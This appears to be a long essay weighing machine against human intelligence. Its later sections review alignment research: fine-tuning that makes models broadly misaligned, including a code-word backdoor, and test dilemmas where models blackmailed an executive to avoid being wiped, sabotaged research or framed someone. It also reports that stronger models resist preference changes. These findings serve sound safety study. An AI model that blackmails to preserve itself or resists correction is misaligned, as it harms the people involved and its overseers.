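A similar disagreement became public in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people seem general only to themselves. According to The Decoder, his example was chess, which he said "we suck" at because we lack the speed and memory to explore enough moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

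Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues responded that this misses the point even if brains are approximately Turing-complete. They argue that with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", and that we don't notice the rest because we can't perceive our own blind spots. They mention that many animals do things we can't do well, such as navigating by echoes.

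Both sides appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Suppose a learner has to predict whether each of two unfamiliar mushrooms is poisonous. Both could be poisonous, or neither, or only the first, or only the second. If these four possibilities are equally likely whatever the learner has seen before, any pair of guesses will get one mushroom right on average, so a botanist who learns carefully from experience will do no better than someone tossing a coin.

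Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no system with finite resources can do well at everything. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent.

But the no free lunch theorem makes the unrealistic assumption that all problems are equally likely. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains, we could then learn nothing about new examples from past ones. In the real world, poisonous mushrooms often resemble each other. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the same point by showing that almost no random data can be compressed much, whereas real data has patterns that allow a much shorter description. The paper finds that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns, and that networks designed for images have biases that help even with very different data, such as tables.

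A learner suited to these patterns can therefore do well on a very wide range of real problems. The theorem doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead at anything useful, because another mind might fit the real world better than ours. If LeCun is right that evolution specialised us for a narrow range of tasks, other minds may be able to surpass us by even more than Hassabis's description of the brain suggests.

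### The cost of thinking slowly

Hassabis and Deutsch are talking about what a brain could do with enough time, and the time needed can be absurdly long. A machine that works on a problem for one hour at 10^15 operations a second carries out 3.6 × 10^18 operations. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 10^11 years to do the same, roughly eight times the age of the universe. If all eight billion people shared the work perfectly, they would still need about 14 years, and often they couldn't share it because each step would depend on the one before.

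The person and the machine in this example are equally universal, since they can run the same program and get the same answer. Two minds can therefore both be universal in principle and still be separated by a gap that no person could close.

Deutsch would say that people can close the gap between themselves and a faster machine by using the machine. This works for a tool that does what its owner wants, such as a calculator. It wouldn't help against a machine with its own goals, because we would need another machine, just as fast, that did what we wanted.

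However, more speed doesn't always help as much as these numbers suggest. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. In an hour, a person who checked one route a second could check all 2,520 routes through 8 cities. A machine that checked 10^15 routes a second could manage only 13 more cities in the same time, because 21 cities have about 1.2 × 10^18 routes.

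Computers can find the shortest route through far more cities than they could by checking every route, because mathematicians have found ways to rule out most routes without checking them. A mind that was good at finding such methods could be far ahead of one that was merely fast.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, it could do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. Vinge's prisoner, who thinks far faster than the people guarding the house, is an example. Such a mind would have less of an advantage when it had to wait for things like crops and clinical trials, which take months however fast anyone thinks.

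A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. Unlike Bostrom's 1998 definition, this one includes organisations that perform well enough. Of the forms of superintelligence, this one most closely resembles how people came to control gorillas. Copies of one program might work together more easily than people do because they would start with the same knowledge, but they would tend to make the same mistakes.

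A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better. Part of Bostrom's evidence that this is possible is that speeding up an animal's thinking wouldn't make it human. He also mentions people who are otherwise intelligent but lack one ability, such as recognising a tune. If damage to one part of the brain can remove an ability, a part that no human has might add one. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody knows what the new abilities would be.

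Deutsch's argument would rule out a quality superintelligence whose thoughts we could never understand, however much we improved our brains. Neither his argument nor Vinding's argument about language and technology would rule out speed or collective superintelligence, and Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually create the others. Machines could have power over us just by doing what people already do, but much faster or in much greater numbers.

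The comparison with gorillas supports the claim that a much more capable machine could have power over us, as long as it doesn't depend on us and nothing else prevents it from using its advantage. We can't infer from the comparison how likely anyone is to build such a machine or what goals it would have.

The claim about understanding holds only in a weaker form. Hanson is probably right that we could learn the general principles of a superior mind, which gorillas can't do with ours. But knowing how Stockfish works doesn't let anyone reliably predict its next move, and the same would be true of a machine that planned investments or designed medicines. Checking its answers would sometimes help. If it gave two whole numbers as factors of a very large one, we could multiply them ourselves. It would be much harder to check that a plan for a whole economy had no harmful consequences that the machine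 had predicted and we had not.

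## Tests of what machines can do and how they do it

People can sometimes check a machine's answer even when nobody understands how the machine found it. Mathematics now provides the best examples, because a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step of an argument follows from earlier ones.

### Proofs that mathematicians had not found

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems in which many constraints must be satisfied at once. Roughly, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains, even a poor approximate solution to such a problem can be extremely hard to find.

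Suppose that A, B and C can each be 0, 1 or 2, and that counting up from 2 leads back to 0. The rules are that B is one more than A, C is one more than B, and A is one more than C. If A is 0, then B is 1 and C is 2, and all three rules hold. If the last rule is instead that A equals C, no choice satisfies all three, though some choices satisfy two. It's easy to find out whether rules like these have a perfect solution, because choosing one value fixes the others. The difficulty arises when no perfect solution exists. The conjecture is that, given enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a set in which 99% of the rules can hold together from a set in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

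The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here rewrites a message with so much redundancy that a reader can detect errors from only a few symbols. She said it was neither of the codes she would have expected, and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for two of the central claims, it pieced them together from statements scattered through the paper.

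OpenAI released a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, so confirming that it is correct doesn't require anyone to follow it. On this problem, the machine outperformed human experts, who had been trying to prove the conjecture for more than twenty years.

It's less clear that the machine thought in an alien way. Moshkovitz was describing the finished construction, and a very patient person might have produced something equally strange. She still suspects there is another proof that uses a more natural code. An earlier result looks much more like the work of a well-read mathematician. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and human mathematicians substantially improved on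 its result within weeks.

The October results were also selected from a larger set of attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on fewer than one in ten. But people hadn't solved the others either, so the model's failures aren't evidence that mathematicians are better. The model also did more than fill in the details of what people already believed. The answer to one problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, was the opposite of what most researchers expected.

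More proofs followed in November. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about where certain functions important in the study of prime numbers equal zero. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long, which would take about 200 days to read at one line a second without sleeping.

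A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, on the same day. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of terms grows rapidly with the size of the grid, but mathematicians know shortcuts for calculating the determinant. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both companies proved this, but that Anthropic proved a slightly higher minimum number of steps for the calculation. The two proofs must therefore differ, and more than one company's system can produce a proof of the conjecture.

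### Diagnosing difficult cases

Medical tests compare doctors and machines on cases with a known answer, because no proof checker can verify a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test that Microsoft built from 304 unusually puzzling cases published in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with little information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full record and provides only the information requested. This is harder than diagnosing from a complete case summary because it also requires knowing what to ask, which is part of a doctor's skill.

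Microsoft published further results in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates language models through the steps of a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these scores:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, with textbooks and online references for physicians | 83% | 36% |
| Complex cases, without references for physicians | 83% | 22% |
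| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians worked alone, and EconoTimes notes that Microsoft didn't test teams of specialists. The journal's cases come from every branch of medicine, and a hospital doctor who couldn't explain a strange rash would ask a dermatologist. The comparison therefore puts the physicians at some disadvantage. But most patients see one doctor first, and the rarity of the illnesses alone can't explain the system's lead on emergency cases. It's fair to conclude that the system exceeds individual physicians at this kind of simulated diagnosis. This doesn't show whether its patients would be healthier, and Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston.

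The whole system produced the result, rather than any one language model. In the 2025 version, the coordination method raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points. Microsoft announced the newer results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a lead in virtually every field.

Language models may also be uneven within medicine. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Boston, gave 29 standard cases to 21 models during 2025. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that they were poor at listing the illnesses that might explain the early symptoms. Medical students learn to make such a list and then narrow it down. A model that names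 the right illness without making a good list may be using a different method. But experienced doctors also recognise some illnesses at once, so this doesn't prove that the models' method is unlike any human one.

### Working out the rules of a game

Wide reading gives language models an advantage in mathematics and medicine. Chollet's ARC puzzles are meant to remove that advantage. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games that nobody has seen before. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Like the earlier puzzles, the games are meant to favour people, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

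Before the launch, the organisers published a few preview games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people played them over 3,900 times, mostly successfully. The best AI system scored 12.58%.

The scores depend on how many actions a player needs. In the scoring rules that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out, the number for people on each level is an upper median of the best human results, which makes it a demanding standard but not a record. The score for a completed level is

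(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If the human figure is 20 actions, an AI that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. The organisers take a weighted average of the level scores in each game, then average the results over all the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, according to figures Mowshowitz collected. A model could score 79% by solving every level with about 12% more actions than the human figure each time, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that it failed a fifth of the levels.

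These scores all come from the organisers' standard harness, which lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses as it plays. A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model, and changing it doesn't change the model's weights. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with an adapted harness, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

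Whether people still lead on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on which setup counts. Constantin credits the harness in the headline, but the harness couldn't win a game unless the model was able to play it. Tests of apes raise a similar problem, because a chimpanzee may fail for reasons unrelated to its understanding. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do in favourable conditions, and the lower score is better evidence of what somebody would get from it without special preparation. Either way, a human lead that looked enormous in March had nearly disappeared by November.

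### Whether models answer as people do

Scores like these show who does better, but a machine could get the same score as a person while making quite different mistakes. The study CogGym tested whether models give the same answers as people, whether or not those answers are correct.

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments were about common sense. For example, participants judged who was to blame for an accident, what someone was thinking, or how objects in a video would move. An AI agent converted each experiment into a standard format, and a researcher checked that the converted version matched the original. The models got the same instructions and answer options as people, and did each trial ten times.

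The main measure was R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. It ranges from 0, for no straight-line relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. To estimate how high a model could realistically score, Wu and colleagues randomly split the human participants in half and compared the two halves, correcting statistically for the smaller groups.

| Type of experiment | Best model's match with people | People's match with other people |
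|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people better. Among models with published weights, newer ones didn't match people any better on text or images once Wu and colleagues allowed for size, though they did slightly better on video. The models' match to people also improved much more slowly than their scores on tests of mathematics and programming. This supports the view that a model can become much more capable without becoming much more like a person.

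Wu and colleagues checked whether poor matches between models and people arose because the models were right and the people were wrong, using the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, which wasn't a significant difference. Gemini also tended to match people more closely on experiments where it was more accurate relative to them. The sample is small, but these results don't suggest that superhuman accuracy caused the poor matches. Most of the other experiments had no correct answer, since they concerned matters such as how much blame somebody deserves.

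Unreliable experiments aren't a good explanation either. The researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. Some models could name the papers the experiments came from, so their training data probably described the experiments, but models that recognised an experiment didn't match its results significantly better.

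However, the gap between 0.59 and 0.93 may overstate how much models differ from people. The human figures compare groups, and averaging over a group removes individual quirks. Suppose people's quirks vary as much as the average answers do from one question to the next. Two groups of 25 people would then score about 0.92 against each other, but a single person would score only 0.5 against the overall average. Asking a model the same question ten times doesn't remove its consistent quirks, so the model is more like one person than a group. By this standard, a model that scored 0.59 might be no more unusual than a typical person.

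R² can also be high when a model's answers differ from people's. If people give four characters blame scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, a model that gives them 50, 55, 60 and 65 gets a perfect 1, though its scores span only 15 points and people's span 60. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked the models to predict how people's answers would be spread, and measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1. By the same measure, halves of the human participants differed from each other by 0.05 to 0.07. The models' lowest errors were 0.10 for text, which is fairly good, 0.15 for images, and 0.25 for video, which is poor.

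Gemini matched people least on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. Toddlers and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks in the test battery, so language models seem unusual in an area where very different animals are competent. But a model that misjudges where a ball will land might misunderstand motion or just have trouble seeing the ball, and Wu and colleagues mention both possibilities.

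### Language and storytelling

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews experiments in which models equal or exceed people on some language tasks but seem to process the sentences differently. This is surprising because models learn language from what people have written, so they ought to be most like us there.

One task is to match a verb to its subject. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", "holds" goes with "man", although "cabinet" is closer. Sentences like this get harder for people as more words and nouns come between the subject and the verb. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that several early language models did worse than chance on such sentences, while people generally did better.

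Andrew Lampinen later noticed that people in these experiments had received instructions and the models hadn't. When he gave two example sentences to two versions of a model called Chinchilla, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger did better on almost all the sentences. Leavens and colleagues made the same complaint about comparisons between children and apes, that a difference in preparation had been mistaken for a difference in ability.

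The models probably do better than people here because of memory. A model can use every word of the passage as it works, whereas a person has to hold the beginning of a sentence in mind while reading the rest. People with more memory might do as well as the models, so this looks like a difference of degree by the definition used so far.

Another experiment gives better evidence that people and models reach their answers differently. People used a four-point scale to rate how natural sentences sounded. When they read other text first, their ratings moved towards the middle, so that bad sentences seemed better and good ones worse. When Jang and colleagues showed a picture instead, this effect mostly disappeared in people but appeared in models that can process images. Lappin suggests that people set the picture aside while judging the sentence, whereas a model mixes it into everything that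 follows. The overall ratings of people and most of the models were still very similar, with correlations of up to 0.89, so the correlations alone would not have revealed the difference.

People may still be better at telling a coherent story. In another study that Lappin describes, people and five models wrote stories to go with sequences of film images. The researchers scored the stories on features such as whether the same characters kept appearing. People averaged 0.50 and the best models 0.45. With a longer set of instructions, the scores were 0.48 and 0.46. This is weak evidence about the best current systems, since the models included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5, which have much stronger successors. The score also measures only a few of the things that make a story good.

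The same researchers found that human stories were less predictable, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that a model's predictions leave for each word. Measured with one of the models, perplexity was about 14 for human stories and between 3 and 4 for most stories by other models. Lappin thinks this may reflect human originality. It might also reflect the use of a language model to measure perplexity, because one language model would be expected to predict another's text more easily.

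All these tests give the model text, images or video. None requires it to handle a real object, so they can't show whether machines have caught up with people at tying shoelaces or repairing a pump.

### From performance to mechanism

One program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and we couldn't tell them apart from their answers alone, however many we checked. But if they had to add the numbers from 1 to 200 instead, the first program would have twice as much work and the second almost no more.

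A high score is therefore poor evidence about mechanism, but researchers can learn more by changing the input and seeing what happens to the answer, as Jang and colleagues did with pictures. In an older and more striking example, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) studied image features that people can't see. They altered a photograph of a dog, for instance, so slightly that a person wouldn't notice but an existing network would classify it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole collection, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures could recognise unaltered photographs of cats and other things far more often than chance.

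The invisible changes must have contained patterns that really are associated with cats, so the networks had achieved similar skill partly in a different way. Speed alone can't explain this difference. However, this evidence concerns image networks of that period and doesn't show how today's language models solve problems.

Researchers can also look inside a network. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a good subject because it learned only by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for ideas that might be new to people. They compared the activity when AlphaZero evaluated a strong line of play and a weaker one, and looked for patterns that consistently separated the two. They treated each such pattern as a candidate chess concept.

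The researchers then discarded patterns that were already common in human games or that didn't help another network choose better moves after learning from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining patterns, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles. Some of the improvement might have come from practice, and four players is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a machine can have knowledge that the best human experts lack but can learn.

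Hanson and Deutsch would expect this, since they think people could understand the ideas of a more capable mind. But Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were teachable. AlphaZero might have had others that no grandmaster could learn, and the researchers would have excluded them. The study shows that some unfamiliar ideas can be learned, but not how many.

Language models are much more closely connected to human thought than AlphaZero is, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Predicting how an argument will continue is easier for a network that represents something like the ideas in it. This is a reason to expect some similarity between the mechanisms of language models and those of human thought, and CogGym's finding that larger models answer more as people do is consistent with it. But a network can predict a sentence about pain without having the process that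 makes a person in pain cry out.

Networks also seem to become more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. They checked whether both kinds represented the same things as similar, for instance whether both placed a lake closer to a river than to a bicycle. The agreement was far from complete, but it grew as the networks became larger and more capable. Huh and colleagues proposed that different networks are converging on the same model of the world.

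If they are right, a capable brain might converge on it too, and very capable machines would be less alien than Moshkovitz's remark suggests. But two networks can resemble each other because people took all the photographs and wrote all the captions. Two minds could also agree about which things are similar, as these networks do, and still reason about those things very differently.

Other evidence comes from single neurons, the small units that make up a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Researchers had commonly thought that most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, so this would make such a network easier to understand than many people feared. It wouldn't make the network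 humanlike, because a machine can be understandable and still work differently from a person. An engineer can explain every part of a pocket calculator, for example, but it does arithmetic quite differently from a person.

A model's working notes are easier to interpret than its neurons. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself a compact description of each game, recording the positions of objects and which controls changed them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) sees this as support for his long-standing view that intelligent systems need explicit symbolic models of the world. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how reliable this ability is. A person learning an unfamiliar game might write very similar notes, so in this respect the method looks human. But the notes may omit most of the computation the network did between one line and the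 next.

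## How a model's values relate to its ability

Researchers can make identical copies of a language model, which they cannot do with a chimpanzee. They can train each copy on different examples, then compare how the copies behave and how well they solve problems. They can also compare a series of models, from weak to strong, to see whether preferences shift as ability grows.

Nearly all the evidence is about what models say or do, which may not reveal their final goals. Researchers call a model misaligned when its aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended.

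### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

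Betley and colleagues also trained a copy on secure code, and it behaved normally. Another copy also behaved normally after being trained on the same flawed code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. The flawed code therefore can't have been the whole cause. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it.

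In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain code word appeared in the request. Its answers to other questions were misaligned only when the code word appeared. This comes close to varying a model's values while holding its ability fixed, because the weights, and so everything the model had learned, were the same in both cases. To check whether training changed the model's ability in the other versions, we would want scores on unrelated tests, such as mathematics, from before and after the training. The quality of the code is a poor guide to ability, since it takes some skill to write a flaw that nobody notices.

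Other researchers have produced the effect without any code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports had the same result in three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The models could still refuse directly harmful requests, so they hadn't simply lost their restraints. A very small change to the weights was enough. The weights in one part of a network form a grid. A grid with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, for example, contains 16 million weights, but the researchers could cause broad misalignment with a change defined by only 8,000 numbers, one for each row and one for each column. They multiplied a weight's row number by its column number to get the change to that weight.

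Training the model to betray programmers also changed its statements about power, so its values seem closely tied to each other. Most of its knowledge, however, would presumably survive such a small change to the model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how close these ties are. Bad training on a narrow task did broad damage, but some questions drew much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which ones from the original model's internal activity as it read each question, before the bad training. They also tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task just as well without so much harm elsewhere, and found no good examples.

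Soligo and colleagues (2026), however, avoided the broad misalignment by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers to other questions. Engineers can therefore train a model to have one bad habit without the others, but only if they set out to do so.

### Changing behaviour while keeping ability

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measured values and ability together. AI agents built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a smaller model out of ten common faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent worked on one fault at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and checked the scores, then tried to improve on them.

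The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults while "largely preserving general capability". They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to design methods for the same tests, did worse than the best agents.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes the fixes as coming "without degrading capabilities", which is slightly stronger than the researchers' own wording. Under either wording, the result is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its ability changes little. It doesn't show that this usually happens, because the agents were looking for methods that preserved ability and would have dropped those that didn't.

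### Teaching a model why

A model might also learn to pass tests of honesty without becoming more honest in general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked at how far good behaviour spreads beyond the situations in the training data. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with the task of serving American interests reads emails showing that it will soon be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. They typically reasoned that they couldn't serve American interests after being wiped, which is the kind of instrumental reasoning Bostrom predicted.

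Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas that offered a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of the model on different data:

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
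| Almost three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The advice was by far the most efficient. It contained about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 85 million in the larger set of dilemmas. It was also much less like the test, since a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Another copy of Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

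The copy that learned from the advice also did best on a broader set of behavioural tests. Training on dilemmas like those in the test carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained on such dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. A model can therefore score zero on one test either because its values have improved or because it has learned what to do in that test.

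After the advice training, the model still identified the opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, it lists threatening Kyle as its first option, works out that the emails could destroy his marriage, and rejects the idea as manipulative. Its assigned goal and its ability to work out how blackmail would serve that goal were the same as before, but what it would do to achieve the goal had changed.

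Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came mostly from the text the model had learned from. Its safety training had consisted largely of ordinary conversations, so when it acted alone in a dramatic story, it did what an AI in such a story might be expected to do. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later training with rewards. These results fit Heylighen's claim that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, but the values they absorb can be those of fictional villains.

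Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less encouraging about this kind of training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports the best of many methods the researchers tried, some of which also generalized poorly.

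Training on 6,000 examples of bad code can spoil a model's answers about nearly everything, yet training on about 10,000 examples of refusing temptation hardly helps even with similar temptations. One possible reason for the difference is that developers have already trained the model to act as a helpful assistant. Another example of good behaviour fits that character and so teaches the model little, whereas secretly harming a user with bad code doesn't fit it, so the model has to learn a different character. Nobody has established this explanation, but if it is right, explaining the reasons for good behaviour might work better because it reveals more about the character.

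### Whether stronger models have firmer preferences

Training experiments don't show how values change as models become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared 23 models of very different ability. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

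Researchers first checked whether the models' preferences formed cycles, such as preferring an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum, and a plum to an apple. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

They also tested whether a single list of scores could explain a model's choices. Each event gets an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

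Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If a parrot has an average of 1, a painting has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. Scores like these predicted the choices of more capable models better. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

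More capable models also had preferences more like each other's and were more opposed to gaining power by force. They were less willing to have their preferences changed in future, as Bostrom would expect. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean today's models actively resist such changes.

The consistency is real, but it may have less to do with wanting things than it seems. A weak model that misunderstands half the questions will contradict itself whatever it prefers, so some of the trend could come from stronger models understanding the questions better. Consistent rankings also don't require motives. A model that ranked cities by population would never produce a cycle, but that wouldn't show that it wanted cities to grow. The test of open questions helps a little, but saying which painting to save from a fire is very different from going in to save it.

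Making models choose between A and B also turns a slight leaning into a choice. This matters for the study's most striking claim, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's scores for different numbers of lives,

score = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, a measures how much the number matters, and b depends on the country. If a is the same for both countries, the rate of exchange is e raised to the power of (difference in b) ÷ a. It comes out at about ten if the difference is 2.3 and a is 1, but also if the difference is 0.23 and a is 0.1. In the second case, the model hardly favours either country. The rate is high because the model pays so little attention to how many people die, which is disturbing in a different way.

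### Repeated errors and scattered errors

Another group of researchers reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent things are less coherent, meaning that their behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of one goal. He asked acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five of them ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence. In every category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

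However, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and people may just find it harder to see what a more intelligent creature is trying to do. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* also objects that a system's influence on the world matters more than its coherence. For example, a government with feuding departments is less coherent than a limpet but can affect the world far more, such as by building a dam.

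Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave models the same problem many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. For four imaginary models that each answer a question four times, where the right answer is 10, the division works like this:

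| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Scattered | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Mixed | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Improved | 10, 12, 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The steady and scattered models have the same total error, but the steady one behaves as if it were aiming at 14. Hägele and colleagues compare the steady model's kind of error to pursuing the wrong goal, and the scattered model's kind to an industrial accident. They call the share in the last column error-incoherence.

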